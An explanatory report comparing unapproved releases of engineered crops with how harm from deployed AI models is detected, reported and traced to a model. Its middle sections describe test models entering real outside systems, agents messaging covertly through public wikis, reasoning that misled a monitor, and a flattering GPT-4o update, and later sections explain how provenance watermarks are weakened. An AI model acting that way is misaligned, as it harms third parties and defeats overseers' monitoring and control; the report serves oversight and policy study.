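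The inquiry ended in October 2007 without enough evidence to act against Bayer or the research station. One difficulty was the five-year gap between the last trial and the discovery. The USA Rice Federation (2007) criticised the inquiry's lack of significant findings. In 2008, Congress told USDA to improve developers' record-keeping and the availability of their genetic samples, which could help in a similar case.

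The clean-up did not depend on finding the source, however. Once investigators knew which varieties contained the events, USDA could halt the planting of Clearfield 131 and the industry could ask farmers not to plant Cheniere in 2007. In AgriLife Today's *Rice industry tackles export problem* (2006), Texas rice researcher Garry McCauley called the voluntary Cheniere measure "a very feasible way" of regaining export markets.

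### Wheat and grass that reappeared

In spring 2013 an Oregon farmer sprayed an 80-acre field with the weedkiller glyphosate, and some self-sown wheat survived. A scientist at Oregon State University tested the plants and alerted USDA on 3 May. The wheat carried a Monsanto genetic modification that the company had tested at about 100 sites in 16 states between 1998 and 2005, but never in that field.

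Investigators sampled the farmer's own harvests and 100 businesses that had sold or bought the same seed, and found no more of the unapproved wheat. The Congressional Research Service's *Unapproved Genetically Modified Wheat Discovered in Oregon and Montana* reports that USDA considered the Oregon find isolated and could not explain it. In 2014 a different Monsanto wheat turned up at a Montana research centre that had hosted trials until 2003, and neither find was the source of the other.

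USDA verified a DNA test for the Oregon wheat. The test could detect one engineered kernel among 200 and was more specific than the StarLink strips, but it needed smaller batches. To be 99% sure of finding engineered wheat that made up 0.1% of a load, an inspector would need to test about 4,600 kernels, the same number as for StarLink, but in 23 batches instead of six.

Monsanto's wheat has since reappeared in Washington State. Clark and Maselko describe 22 plants found there in 2016, which they link to a trial that ended in 2001, and USDA confirmed another find in 2019. American farmers may now lawfully grow one engineered wheat, the drought-tolerant HB4 from the Argentine company Bioceres, which USDA cleared in August 2024. That decision did not cover Monsanto's wheat.

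Creeping bentgrass, a perennial used on golf courses, has proved harder to contain. The Scotts Company tested a glyphosate-resistant version, and evidence in a 2003 lawsuit showed that the modified grass had pollinated wild relatives near a test site. Clark and Maselko cite a study that found the resistance gene in wild grass 3.8 km beyond the control area. In 2007 Scotts agreed to pay $500,000, the legal maximum, for violations in its trials. These included missing records and letting the grass form pollen.

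The engineered grass later established itself along irrigation canals in eastern Oregon and western Idaho, where a common weedkiller no longer controls it. In 2015 Scotts agreed with USDA not to sell the grass and to help manage the plants that had escaped. USDA approved the grass anyway in January 2017, ending federal regulation while it was still growing wild.

### Destruction, dilution and approval

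Destroying a crop before sale can undo a release completely, but only if someone catches the problem while the crop is still in one place. In ProdiGene's case, 500,000 bushels of soybeans were destroyed because of a small number of corn plants. Destroying the crop would have been impossible for Bt10, which had gone out in more than a thousand shipments before anyone reported it.

The Bt10 and Event 32 incidents instead ended mainly through dilution. The companies removed the remaining seed, and the grain already sold mixed with much larger amounts of ordinary corn and was eventually eaten. Dilution works well for corn because most American farmers buy new hybrid seed every year. It would not work for bentgrass, which spreads and survives without being replanted.

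The Rice 601 case ended in a third way, with USDA approving the rice on 24 November 2006. Bayer had requested approval although it had no plans to sell the rice, and USDA relied on 601's similarity to the two rice lines already approved. Approval lifted USDA's restrictions but did not remove any of the rice.

Critics thought this was too lenient on Bayer. The Center for Food Safety accused USDA of choosing "to approve - rather than recall" the rice. Its earlier statement, *Unapproved genetically engineered rice found in food supply*, suggested that Bayer wanted to limit its liability. APHIS, the USDA branch that handled the decision, received many comments that it had less evidence than usual. Some commenters added that resemblance to approved rice proved nothing about 601. That concern is reasonable in principle, because a gene inserted at a new place can disturb the plant's other genes.

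Still, the evidence suggested the risk was low. Regulators had already assessed two very similar plants, and the FDA saw no safety concern in the traces of 601. The stronger objection is that approving a product after its release puts pressure on regulators, because rejecting it would mean declaring food already on sale unlawful. Approval also did little to restore exports, since other countries could still refuse the rice.

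### Should regulators tolerate traces?

In March 2007 USDA set out a low-level presence policy that allowed it to take no remedial action over such traces if the plant qualified for the agency's simplified trial procedure and resembled an engineered crop it had already approved. To qualify for that procedure, a plant must not be a noxious weed or produce drugs or industrial compounds, and its inserted genes must have a known function, among other conditions. ProdiGene's corn would not have qualified. USDA could penalise a developer even when it left the traces in place.

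The policy did not bind the other agencies. In May 2007 the EPA repeated that food containing an engineered pesticide needed a residue limit or an exemption, however small the amount. The FDA had begun offering developers an early safety review of new proteins in crops still under trial, so that it would have some evidence if traces escaped. By 2008 it had completed seven of these reviews but had not published them, although it had promised to.

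There are good practical reasons to tolerate some traces. Most of the officials GAO asked, including people from industry and consumer groups, expected more low-level releases. Removing every trace can cost far more than the danger justifies, as it arguably would have with Bt10, whose protein was already lawful in food. The policy also lets inspectors concentrate on less familiar crops. When the Oregon wheat appeared, USDA said it would not remove traces from the food supply, because the FDA had concluded in 2004 that the wheat was as safe as ordinary wheat.

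The main argument against the policy is that it may weaken developers' reasons to contain their trials, because if regulators usually let traces stay, a careless company saves money while others bear the cost. The policy also depends on how regulators judge similarity, and much of the evidence comes from the developer. Foreign buyers also need not accept the regulators' decision. Japan, South Korea and the European Union had zero-tolerance rules for unapproved varieties, so rice that US regulators considered harmless could still be unsaleable there.

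The policy seems sensible for food safety but inadequate for trade. In 2008 USDA proposed adding criteria for tolerable traces to its regulations. It withdrew the whole proposal in February 2015, partly because the scope was unclear, according to a 2016 GAO report.

### Losses without illness

The largest losses came from customers who stopped buying. Japan banned American long-grain rice after the August 2006 announcement. European ports turned away so many shipments after testing that trade with the European Union, which had taken up to 10% of American long-grain exports, effectively ended.

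Estimates of the damage vary widely. Endres and Gardner found that rice futures fell sharply but had recovered by the end of September. They thought that only farmers who sold within about four weeks of the announcement would have been affected by the drop, but they wrote in December 2006, before the longer-term effects on exports were clear. The environmental group's figure of $741 million to $1.285 billion covers much more, including seed tests, cleaning elevators and foreign recalls.

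Other releases cost exporters much less. Syngenta paid to test corn for Bt10 and to send loads that tested positive to countries that accepted them, and a trade group said exporters lost no significant market share. USDA quickly told trading partners how closely Event 32 resembled Event 22, which Japan and others already accepted. Japan and South Korea stopped buying some American wheat after the Oregon find, but resumed within months when tests of shipments found nothing. In 2014, Monsanto settled with wheat farmers without admitting liability, agreeing to a $2.1 million fund and $250,000 for growers' associations.

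Rice growers sued Bayer, but at first it was unclear whether they could win. In the StarLink litigation, a court had ruled that farmers could claim for purely financial losses if pollen drift or later mixing had contaminated their crops, but not if they had unknowingly bought contaminated seed. The court reasoned that seed buyers could have protected themselves by contract. This ruling threatened the rice cases because 601 had probably spread through seed. Bayer also argued that the farmers were partly at fault.

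Juries nevertheless found against Bayer in the early trials, and in July 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle the claims of about 11,000 growers. USDA had imposed no penalty. The threat of such lawsuits probably affects how much a developer spends on containment more than the threat of fines does, even when regulators tolerate the traces.

### The releases nobody found

These discoveries depended largely on luck. The farmer found the Oregon wheat only because he happened to spray the one weedkiller it could survive, and tests of commercial grain detected rice 601 years after its trials had ended. USDA's discovery of the ProdiGene corn is the clearest case of an inspection working as intended.

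Developers reported most of the smaller breaches in field trials. USDA recorded 712 violations or possible violations between January 2003 and August 2007, of which 98 suggested a release into the environment. Its own inspections found problems in about 4% of trials under full permits and 2% of those under the simplified procedure. These low rates are weak evidence that genes did not spread, because inspectors checked records, looked over the sites and questioned staff but did not routinely test nearby plants for escaped DNA.

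USDA relied on developers to volunteer test methods and samples. Companies had cooperated, but USDA's rules did not require them to. The EPA's rule after StarLink covered only engineered pesticides that a company registered, so it left out discarded ones such as Bt10. Endres and Gardner proposed that developers submit a test for every variety before growing it outdoors. This would be a modest burden for a company that already knows the DNA sequence, and it might have shortened Riceland's months of uncertainty.

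The known cases are therefore a poor guide to the total number of releases. Five of the six releases that GAO lists, counting StarLink, involved familiar genes for resisting insects or weedkillers, which commercial laboratories are most likely to test for. An unusual gene in a crop that few foreign buyers inspect could go unnoticed for years. GAO concluded that the number of unauthorised releases into the environment was unknown. In 2016 it found that USDA still had little information even on how often approved engineered crops mixed with ordinary ones, because USDA had generally not asked farmers about this in past surveys.

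## How is harm from a deployed AI model noticed?

Most escaped crops were discovered because someone outside the developer happened to test for them. A company that hosts an AI model has an advantage over a seed company because it can record every request to the model and every answer. But these records help only if someone reviews them. For months in 2026, Anthropic had logs showing that its models had entered other organisations' computers, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed.

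### Automated checks on traffic

A host can use software to inspect each request before the model answers it, and each answer before the user sees it. The usual tool is a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into categories, such as chemistry homework and requests for help with a poison. A classifier works almost instantly, so it can block an answer as well as record it. The *International AI Safety Report* update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) concludes that monitoring catches some undesired behaviour but has substantial limitations. It reports that skilled attackers given ten attempts still bypass models' safeguards about half the time.

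Some misuse can be detected only across many requests. In February 2026, Google announced that people with commercial motives had tried to copy Gemini's abilities by distillation. One session involved more than 100,000 prompts, according to Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026). Each prompt might have looked ordinary on its own, but the volume was easy to notice.

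Developers also employ people to investigate what the software flags. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, scams and influence campaigns. In November 2025 the company said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, Fortune, 2025). Such reports show that monitoring finds some serious misuse, but they are poor evidence of how much it misses, because a developer can describe only the cases it caught.

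Classifiers can miss cases because they are built to detect the kinds of harm that somebody anticipated, and because their only input is the conversation. For example, a request for a friendly letter to an elderly widow looks innocent unless the reader knows that the sender is a fraudster.

### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a flattering version of GPT-4o got past several layers of testing. Before release, the results of the company's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. No pre-release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want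 to hear. OpenAI released the model because users liked it, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was badly suited to detecting that the update flattered users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A trial that relies on similar ratings will tend to favour flattery too, because the users being flattered are also the ones rating the answers.

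OpenAI's GPT-4o update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April 2025 and had reached all of them by Friday. VentureBeat (2025) reported complaints from ordinary users, AI experts and former technology executives. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that all free users were back on the old version and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

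OpenAI therefore took about three days to recognise the problem and another two to remove it. That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Having so many users helped to expose the fault within days, but a great many people used the faulty model in the meantime.

User complaints reveal harm best when a change in the model's behaviour is sudden, common and unpleasant. They are less reliable when users enjoy the harmful behaviour, when it affects one person in a million, or when it harms someone other than the user. A fraudster will not report a chatbot for helping with fraud. Complaints may also never reach the developer. A shopper who gets dangerous advice from a shop's chatbot will probably tell the shop, which may not pass the complaint on.

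### What the logs held

Developers regularly test how well their models can break into computers. The tester builds a mock network, hides a piece of information in it and asks the model to find it. The usual safeguards are turned off to measure what the model can do without them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such exercises in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments for all four exercises.

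The incidents show how long harmful behaviour can go unnoticed even when the developer has a complete record of it. They happened in tests, so they do not show how Claude behaves with ordinary customers.

Anthropic looked for incidents in its own tests only because OpenAI had reported one. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Two days later Anthropic began its review, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July Anthropic began notifying the three affected organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

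The review missed a fourth incident, a break-in in January. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task with little supervision, had searched the records for the review and overlooked the transcripts that included the break-in. Anthropic came across them in August, about seven months after the break-in, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber tests and training exercises as well as security tests. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

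The four incidents involved seven runs, so about one in every 1.3 million transcripts Claude reviewed came from a known break-in. If Claude wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, it would produce about 9,200 false alarms, and someone would have to separate the seven real cases from them. The grain industry had the same difficulty with the last traces of StarLink corn.

"No others as severe" also does not rule out less severe cases. In October, Anthropic described further activity by its agents on outside websites. The agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, according to a New York Times report quoted in Willison's (2026) *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, a programmer's running record of these incidents.

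Transcripts are also harder to interpret than to find. Based on its models' written reasoning, Anthropic said in July that they had believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it decided that the written reasoning had not justified such strong claims. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly continued the task.

The same written reasoning can mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic ran its newer monitoring tools on the old transcripts, those designed to block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a tool for reviewing transcripts afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most, in which Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public code library. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences. The tools that did well may also be less reliable on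 new incidents, since known ones are easier to catch.

### The same mistake at other companies

Irregular had also tested models for Meta, Google and OpenAI. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The news site The Information reported the story first. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026).

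Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), and Google made sure the three companies knew. The public learned of the break-ins only on 18 September, from the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had not thought it needed to disclose them because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time after establishing that the company was real.

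OpenAI was quicker to publish. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had entered a real website, and the company disclosed this on 4 August in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026). The post also covers an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and some went beyond the mock network.

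| Tests | When it happened | How it came to light | Time until somebody noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | Anthropic's log review | About three months for the earliest | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | A further look at the logs | About seven months | September |
| Google | May 2026 | Notice from Irregular | About two months | 18 September |
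| Meta | Not public | Probably notice from Irregular | Unknown | 5 August |
| OpenAI, run by Irregular | Not public | Notice from Irregular | Unknown | 4 August |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security monitoring | Three days | 4 August |

AISI did best because it monitored the tests as they ran. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This was ordinary network security and didn't require interpreting the models' reasoning. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring of its tests would have exposed its problem sooner. Katie Moussouris, whose company helps businesses deal with software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers had taken.

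One discovery led to the others, just as the search for rice 601 turned up rice 604. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have reviewed its logs that month, and Irregular might not have warned its other customers. When a developer keeps quiet about an incident, its competitors therefore have one less reason to look for the same fault.

### Outside researchers

People outside the developer can test a publicly available model and look for traces it leaves online, but they cannot read the developer's logs. In September 2026 Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis, which anyone can edit, to exchange thousands of messages for weeks while working on web research tasks. Three of the four researchers then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May.

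Their work prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to check its own sites. It found edits by OpenAI's agents, hundreds of thousands of data queries and failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. The edits seem to have begun on 12 May, as Willison notes, almost five months before the foundation published its findings in October. The evidence was on public pages throughout. OpenAI's chief strategy officer says the company has since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately if a model in training uses the internet improperly.

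Researchers also find faults in the product built around a model. In October 2026, security researchers discovered that public records of internet addresses contained more than 6,800 links to content people had shared from Muse, Meta's assistant. Some of the links led to sensitive information, and Meta paused the sharing feature, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026).

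This kind of work is slow and patchy because it depends on somebody choosing to look in the right place, and it misses anything that happens in private. Testing a model directly partly avoids that problem, but Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may not show up in a test, whoever runs it.

### Victims and the police

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in an intrusion that lasted about five days. OpenAI (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* that Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and had already begun reconstructing events when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI says its own security team had also spotted the unusual activity. Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July as the work of an AI agent. Five days later,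 OpenAI said the models were its own.

Victims are well placed to notice damage but often can't tell what caused it. The harmful software from Mythos 5 was online for about an hour before the code library's automatic defences removed it, by which time 15 computers had run it. Nobody learned from the removal that an AI model had written the software. Anthropic reported this after reviewing its logs. Its other incidents show that a victim may not notice anything at all.

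The police usually get involved even later, after a crime, but they can seize computers and get court orders for records. Prosecutors can also act on what a company has made public. Reuters reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked the company to preserve all documents that might be relevant.

The best evidence often comes from combining the developer's data with evidence from victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini and on investigations by Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies after they have been hacked. Few other developers have a business like Mandiant, so most need victims to contact them.

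### What developers have to report

California and the European Union now require some developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
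| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved |
| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

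SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which limits it to a small number of companies. They report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also has to accept reports from the public. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
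- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

California's reporting threshold is high. If a thief copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt or another of the four conditions was met. The break-ins during the 2026 tests probably did not meet the threshold either, since nobody is known to have been injured and the damage was far from catastrophic.

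The European Union's AI Act covers more, defining serious incidents to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers report these incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, sets the reporting deadlines that the Act leaves out. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it is bound by the Act but not by the code's deadlines. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

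The Act places a separate duty on makers of "high-risk" systems, such as tools for sorting job applications. This duty has had little effect so far because the Act's first major amendment postponed most of the rules for such systems (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, August 2026).

All these deadlines run from when the developer learns of the harm, not from when it occurs. For Anthropic's January break-in, no deadline could have started running until August. This is partly reasonable, since developers can't report what they don't know. But it gives them little reason to search their logs, and a careless company could meet every deadline while noticing very little. A duty to monitor would matter more than a shorter deadline, at least for models the developer hosts.

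### What reaches the public

The public cannot easily tell how many reports developers have filed, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July and OpenAI's of 4 August mention notifying the affected organisations, but neither mentions a filing with California or the AI Office. The public has learned about the 2026 incidents from journalists, outside researchers and companies that chose to disclose them.

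Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on press coverage, so they share its gaps and errors. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI-generated summaries, which the OECD says do not represent its official views. The monitor has at least two entries on the break-in by Meta's model. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) states that the model altered another company's systems, and classifies this as harm to property. Counting entries would therefore count the incident more than once, and someone who read only one entry could misjudge how serious it was. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but not for estimating how often models cause harm.

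### Noticing a model that nobody approved

An unapproved deployment may prompt no complaints, so the evidence has to come from information about who is running the model and where. For a hosted model, the signs include logins from unfamiliar places, one account that many people seem to share, and traffic from a contractor that has finished its work.

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows why checks for misuse are not enough. The chat group that used it reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, so a classifier for cyberattacks would have had little to detect. Checking each user against the approved list might have exposed the group on the first day, although unapproved users are harder to spot when they get in through a contractor's legitimate access.

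The theft of model weights might show up as an unusual data transfer, since a large model's files take up many gigabytes. AISI noticed its runaway tests through a similar sign. But a thief could copy the files slowly, or an employee could carry them out on a disk. The developer would then discover the theft only by luck, for example if the files appeared online or a stranger sold access to a model that behaved suspiciously like its own.

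Licensed models are easier to track if the contract allows audits. When a company releases a model to the public before getting permission, outsiders can see the launch. Secret use inside a company is much harder for them to detect, and they may learn of it only if an employee speaks up. SB 53 protects some employees who do so.

Inspectors looking for StarLink corn could test a scoop from any rail car. Inspectors looking for an AI model on a private server would first have to know that the server exists and then get access to it.

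### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these sources of evidence. DeepSeek has no logs from a hospital's offline copy of R1, because the questions and answers never reach its servers. A developer could distribute the weights with a program that reports on use, but people can run the same weights with a different program. If a business uses R1 through an American cloud company, the cloud company may have logs, but DeepSeek does not.

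Download counts are one indirect sign, giving a rough measure of a model's popularity. They do not measure how many people use it, because one company may download the files hundreds of times for its own machines, while another downloads them once and serves a million customers. They also leave out copies that people share elsewhere.

Internet scans can find some of the computers that are running a model. Popular programs for running open-weight models can answer requests over a network, and some users leave them open to the whole internet, by mistake or for convenience. A scanner can contact many addresses and list those that reply, sometimes with the name of the model. The method misses every machine that is offline or behind a properly configured firewall, so it probably misses most careful criminals.

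Public download pages are another source of evidence, because people who remove a model's safeguards often say so there. Such a listing shows that a dangerous version exists, but not how anyone has used it.

The remaining evidence comes from the harm itself. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children, according to Bengio and colleagues. The original developers could not have seen this in their logs, because the images were made on other people's computers. There may also be little evidence about these models from before their release. Reuters reported that the Trump administration told developers its planned voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models.

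Investigators sometimes recover a tool that a model helped to make. In May 2026 Google described a hacking tool that it had obtained from a criminal group before the group could use it on a large scale. According to The Next Web, Google concluded that the criminals had used AI to develop the tool but did not believe they had used Gemini. Google can search its records of Gemini's use, but the developer of an open-weight model would have no such records if the criminals ran the model on their own machines. Investigators would then have to identify the model from the tool or from the criminals' computers.

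## Can investigators tell which model they are dealing with?

Investigators can often identify a model, but their confidence depends on how much access they have to it. Police who seize a criminal's computer may get the model's weights. Someone investigating a chatbot on a website can usually only send it prompts and read the answers.

An unaltered copy is the easiest to recognise. An investigator can compare the seized file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the hash of the published file. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing even one weight changes the hash, so this method can't recognise a derivative. For harder cases, researchers have developed four kinds of evidence.

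| Evidence | What the investigator needs | Does it need preparation before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the weights | The developer's secret key, and text from the model | Yes |
| Planted response | The secret prompt, and a way to send it | Yes |
| Natural fingerprint | The weights or a way to send prompts, plus records of known models | No |
| Test of descent | The weights of both models, or a way to prompt both | No |

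Research papers often call planted responses "fingerprints". They are really a kind of watermark, because a developer puts them there on purpose.

### Watermarks in the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the most common watermarking scheme, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers don't notice this, but someone with the key can count the green tokens.

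Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. A 200-token passage from an ordinary writer will contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. A passage with 80 green tokens is therefore 4.9 standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce 80 or more in only about two passages per million.

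When a developer hosts a model, its own software nudges the model towards green tokens. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without that software, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. One method trains a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked version until it favours green tokens without the software. Another, GaussMark, adds small, secret random numbers to some of the weights. To check a passage, the developer calculates which small changes to those weights would make the passage more likely, then measures how closely those changes match the secret numbers.

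Both kinds of mark show up in what the model writes, so they could help an investigator who has a phishing email but no access to the model that wrote it.

### Planted responses

A developer can also train a model to give a strange answer to a secret prompt, such as answering a meaningless string of words with the name of an obscure river. An investigator who suspects that a website is running the model can send it the string and check whether the reply names the river. A single match might be a coincidence, so the investigator would try several secret prompts. Ten matches out of ten would almost certainly mean that the website is running the model.

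This method works on a hosted service, although the service's own instructions may interfere. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) includes such instructions in its tests, such as an order to answer only in English. A developer that demonstrates a planted response in public also reveals the prompt that triggers it, so it needs to keep other prompts secret for later use.

Watermarks and planted responses help only if the developer added them before releasing the model. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found that none mentioned provenance techniques. Some developers may have added marks without saying so, but investigators would need their help to detect them, as USDA needed Bayer's tests to recognise rice 601.

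### How long the marks last

People who download a model often change it for ordinary reasons, which can weaken its watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, altered it in several common ways and had each altered version write 100 passages. They set the detectors to flag 5% of unwatermarked passages by mistake. The table gives the share of watermarked passages detected.

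| Change to the model | Green-token watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removing half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Further training on mathematics | 55% | 66% |
| Further training on general web text | 22% | 29% |

Casper and colleagues cite this work when they list compression and the removal of weights among the changes that can make a watermark undetectable. In these results, though, both changes did little damage, which makes sense because people who compress a model try to keep its answers the same, and that also tends to preserve the watermark. Merging and further training are harder for a watermark to survive.

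These figures are for single passages, but an investigator who has the model can generate as many as needed. An unmarked model would trigger the detector about five times in 100 passages. The model retrained on web text triggered it 22 times, almost eight standard deviations more. A watermark too faint to trace one email may therefore still identify a model on a seized computer. The investigator would first need to check that the detector's false alarm rate is 5% on unmarked models writing the same kind of text.

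Newer watermarks survive merging better. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, note that people have shared more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated a merge with the unmarked original and adjusted the model so that the merged version would keep the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Further training on a subject such as mathematics still reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on text about that subject, and to between 28% and 40% on other text.

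Planted responses may last longer, probably because ordinary training data contains nothing like the secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its planted responses survived compression, and that most of its models kept them almost perfectly after further training on two public datasets. But two datasets are a narrow test, and people who adapt models for business often train them on much more data.

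Distillation is different because the new model learns only from the old one's answers. Random numbers hidden in the old weights don't carry over, and neither does a planted response unless the person doing the copying happens to trigger it. But a green-token watermark can carry over because the copied answers contain it. Training a model on watermarked text is one way researchers deliberately build this watermark into weights.

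### Fingerprints a model has anyway

Investigators can also look for features that nobody planted. If they have the weights, they can compare the pattern of numbers in each layer of two models, or feed both models the same text and compare their internal signals. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several such methods on derivatives of known models. Two measures based on the weights gave clearly lower similarity scores for some models after extensive further training. The paper's own method, which tracks how a calculation develops inside the model, gave scores close to 1 for all of them.

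A fingerprint that gives related models a high score is useful only if it gives unrelated models a low one. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) therefore scores fingerprints on how well they separate related pairs of models from unrelated pairs. It uses LeafBench, a collection of 149 models built from seven originals by further training, merging, distillation and other changes.

An investigator who can only send prompts has to identify the model by its behaviour. The tool LLMmap sends a few carefully chosen prompts and compares the answers with those of known models. Another method, KBF, uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the model tends to repeat the same mistakes. For example, one model might always give the same wrong birth year for a minor poet. *AgentProv* (2026) looks at which tool an AI agent picks when several would do the job equally well.

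These methods are better at recognising a model's family than its exact version. *CertClaim* (2026) warns that a legitimate variant of a model may look more like some other model, while an unauthorised derivative may look most like the original. This matters if a recall covers only one faulty version. When OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, an investigator would have had to tell the withdrawn version apart from the one that replaced it.

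### Testing descent with prompts

A fingerprint can suggest that two models are related, but an accusation needs an estimate of how likely the resemblance is to be a coincidence. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this that needs only prompts:

1. Choose random prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
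2. Send them to the suspect, to its suspected parent and to several control models that are known not to be its parent.
3. Count how often the parent's next token matches the suspect's, and do the same for each control.
4. Check whether the parent matches the suspect significantly more often than every control does.

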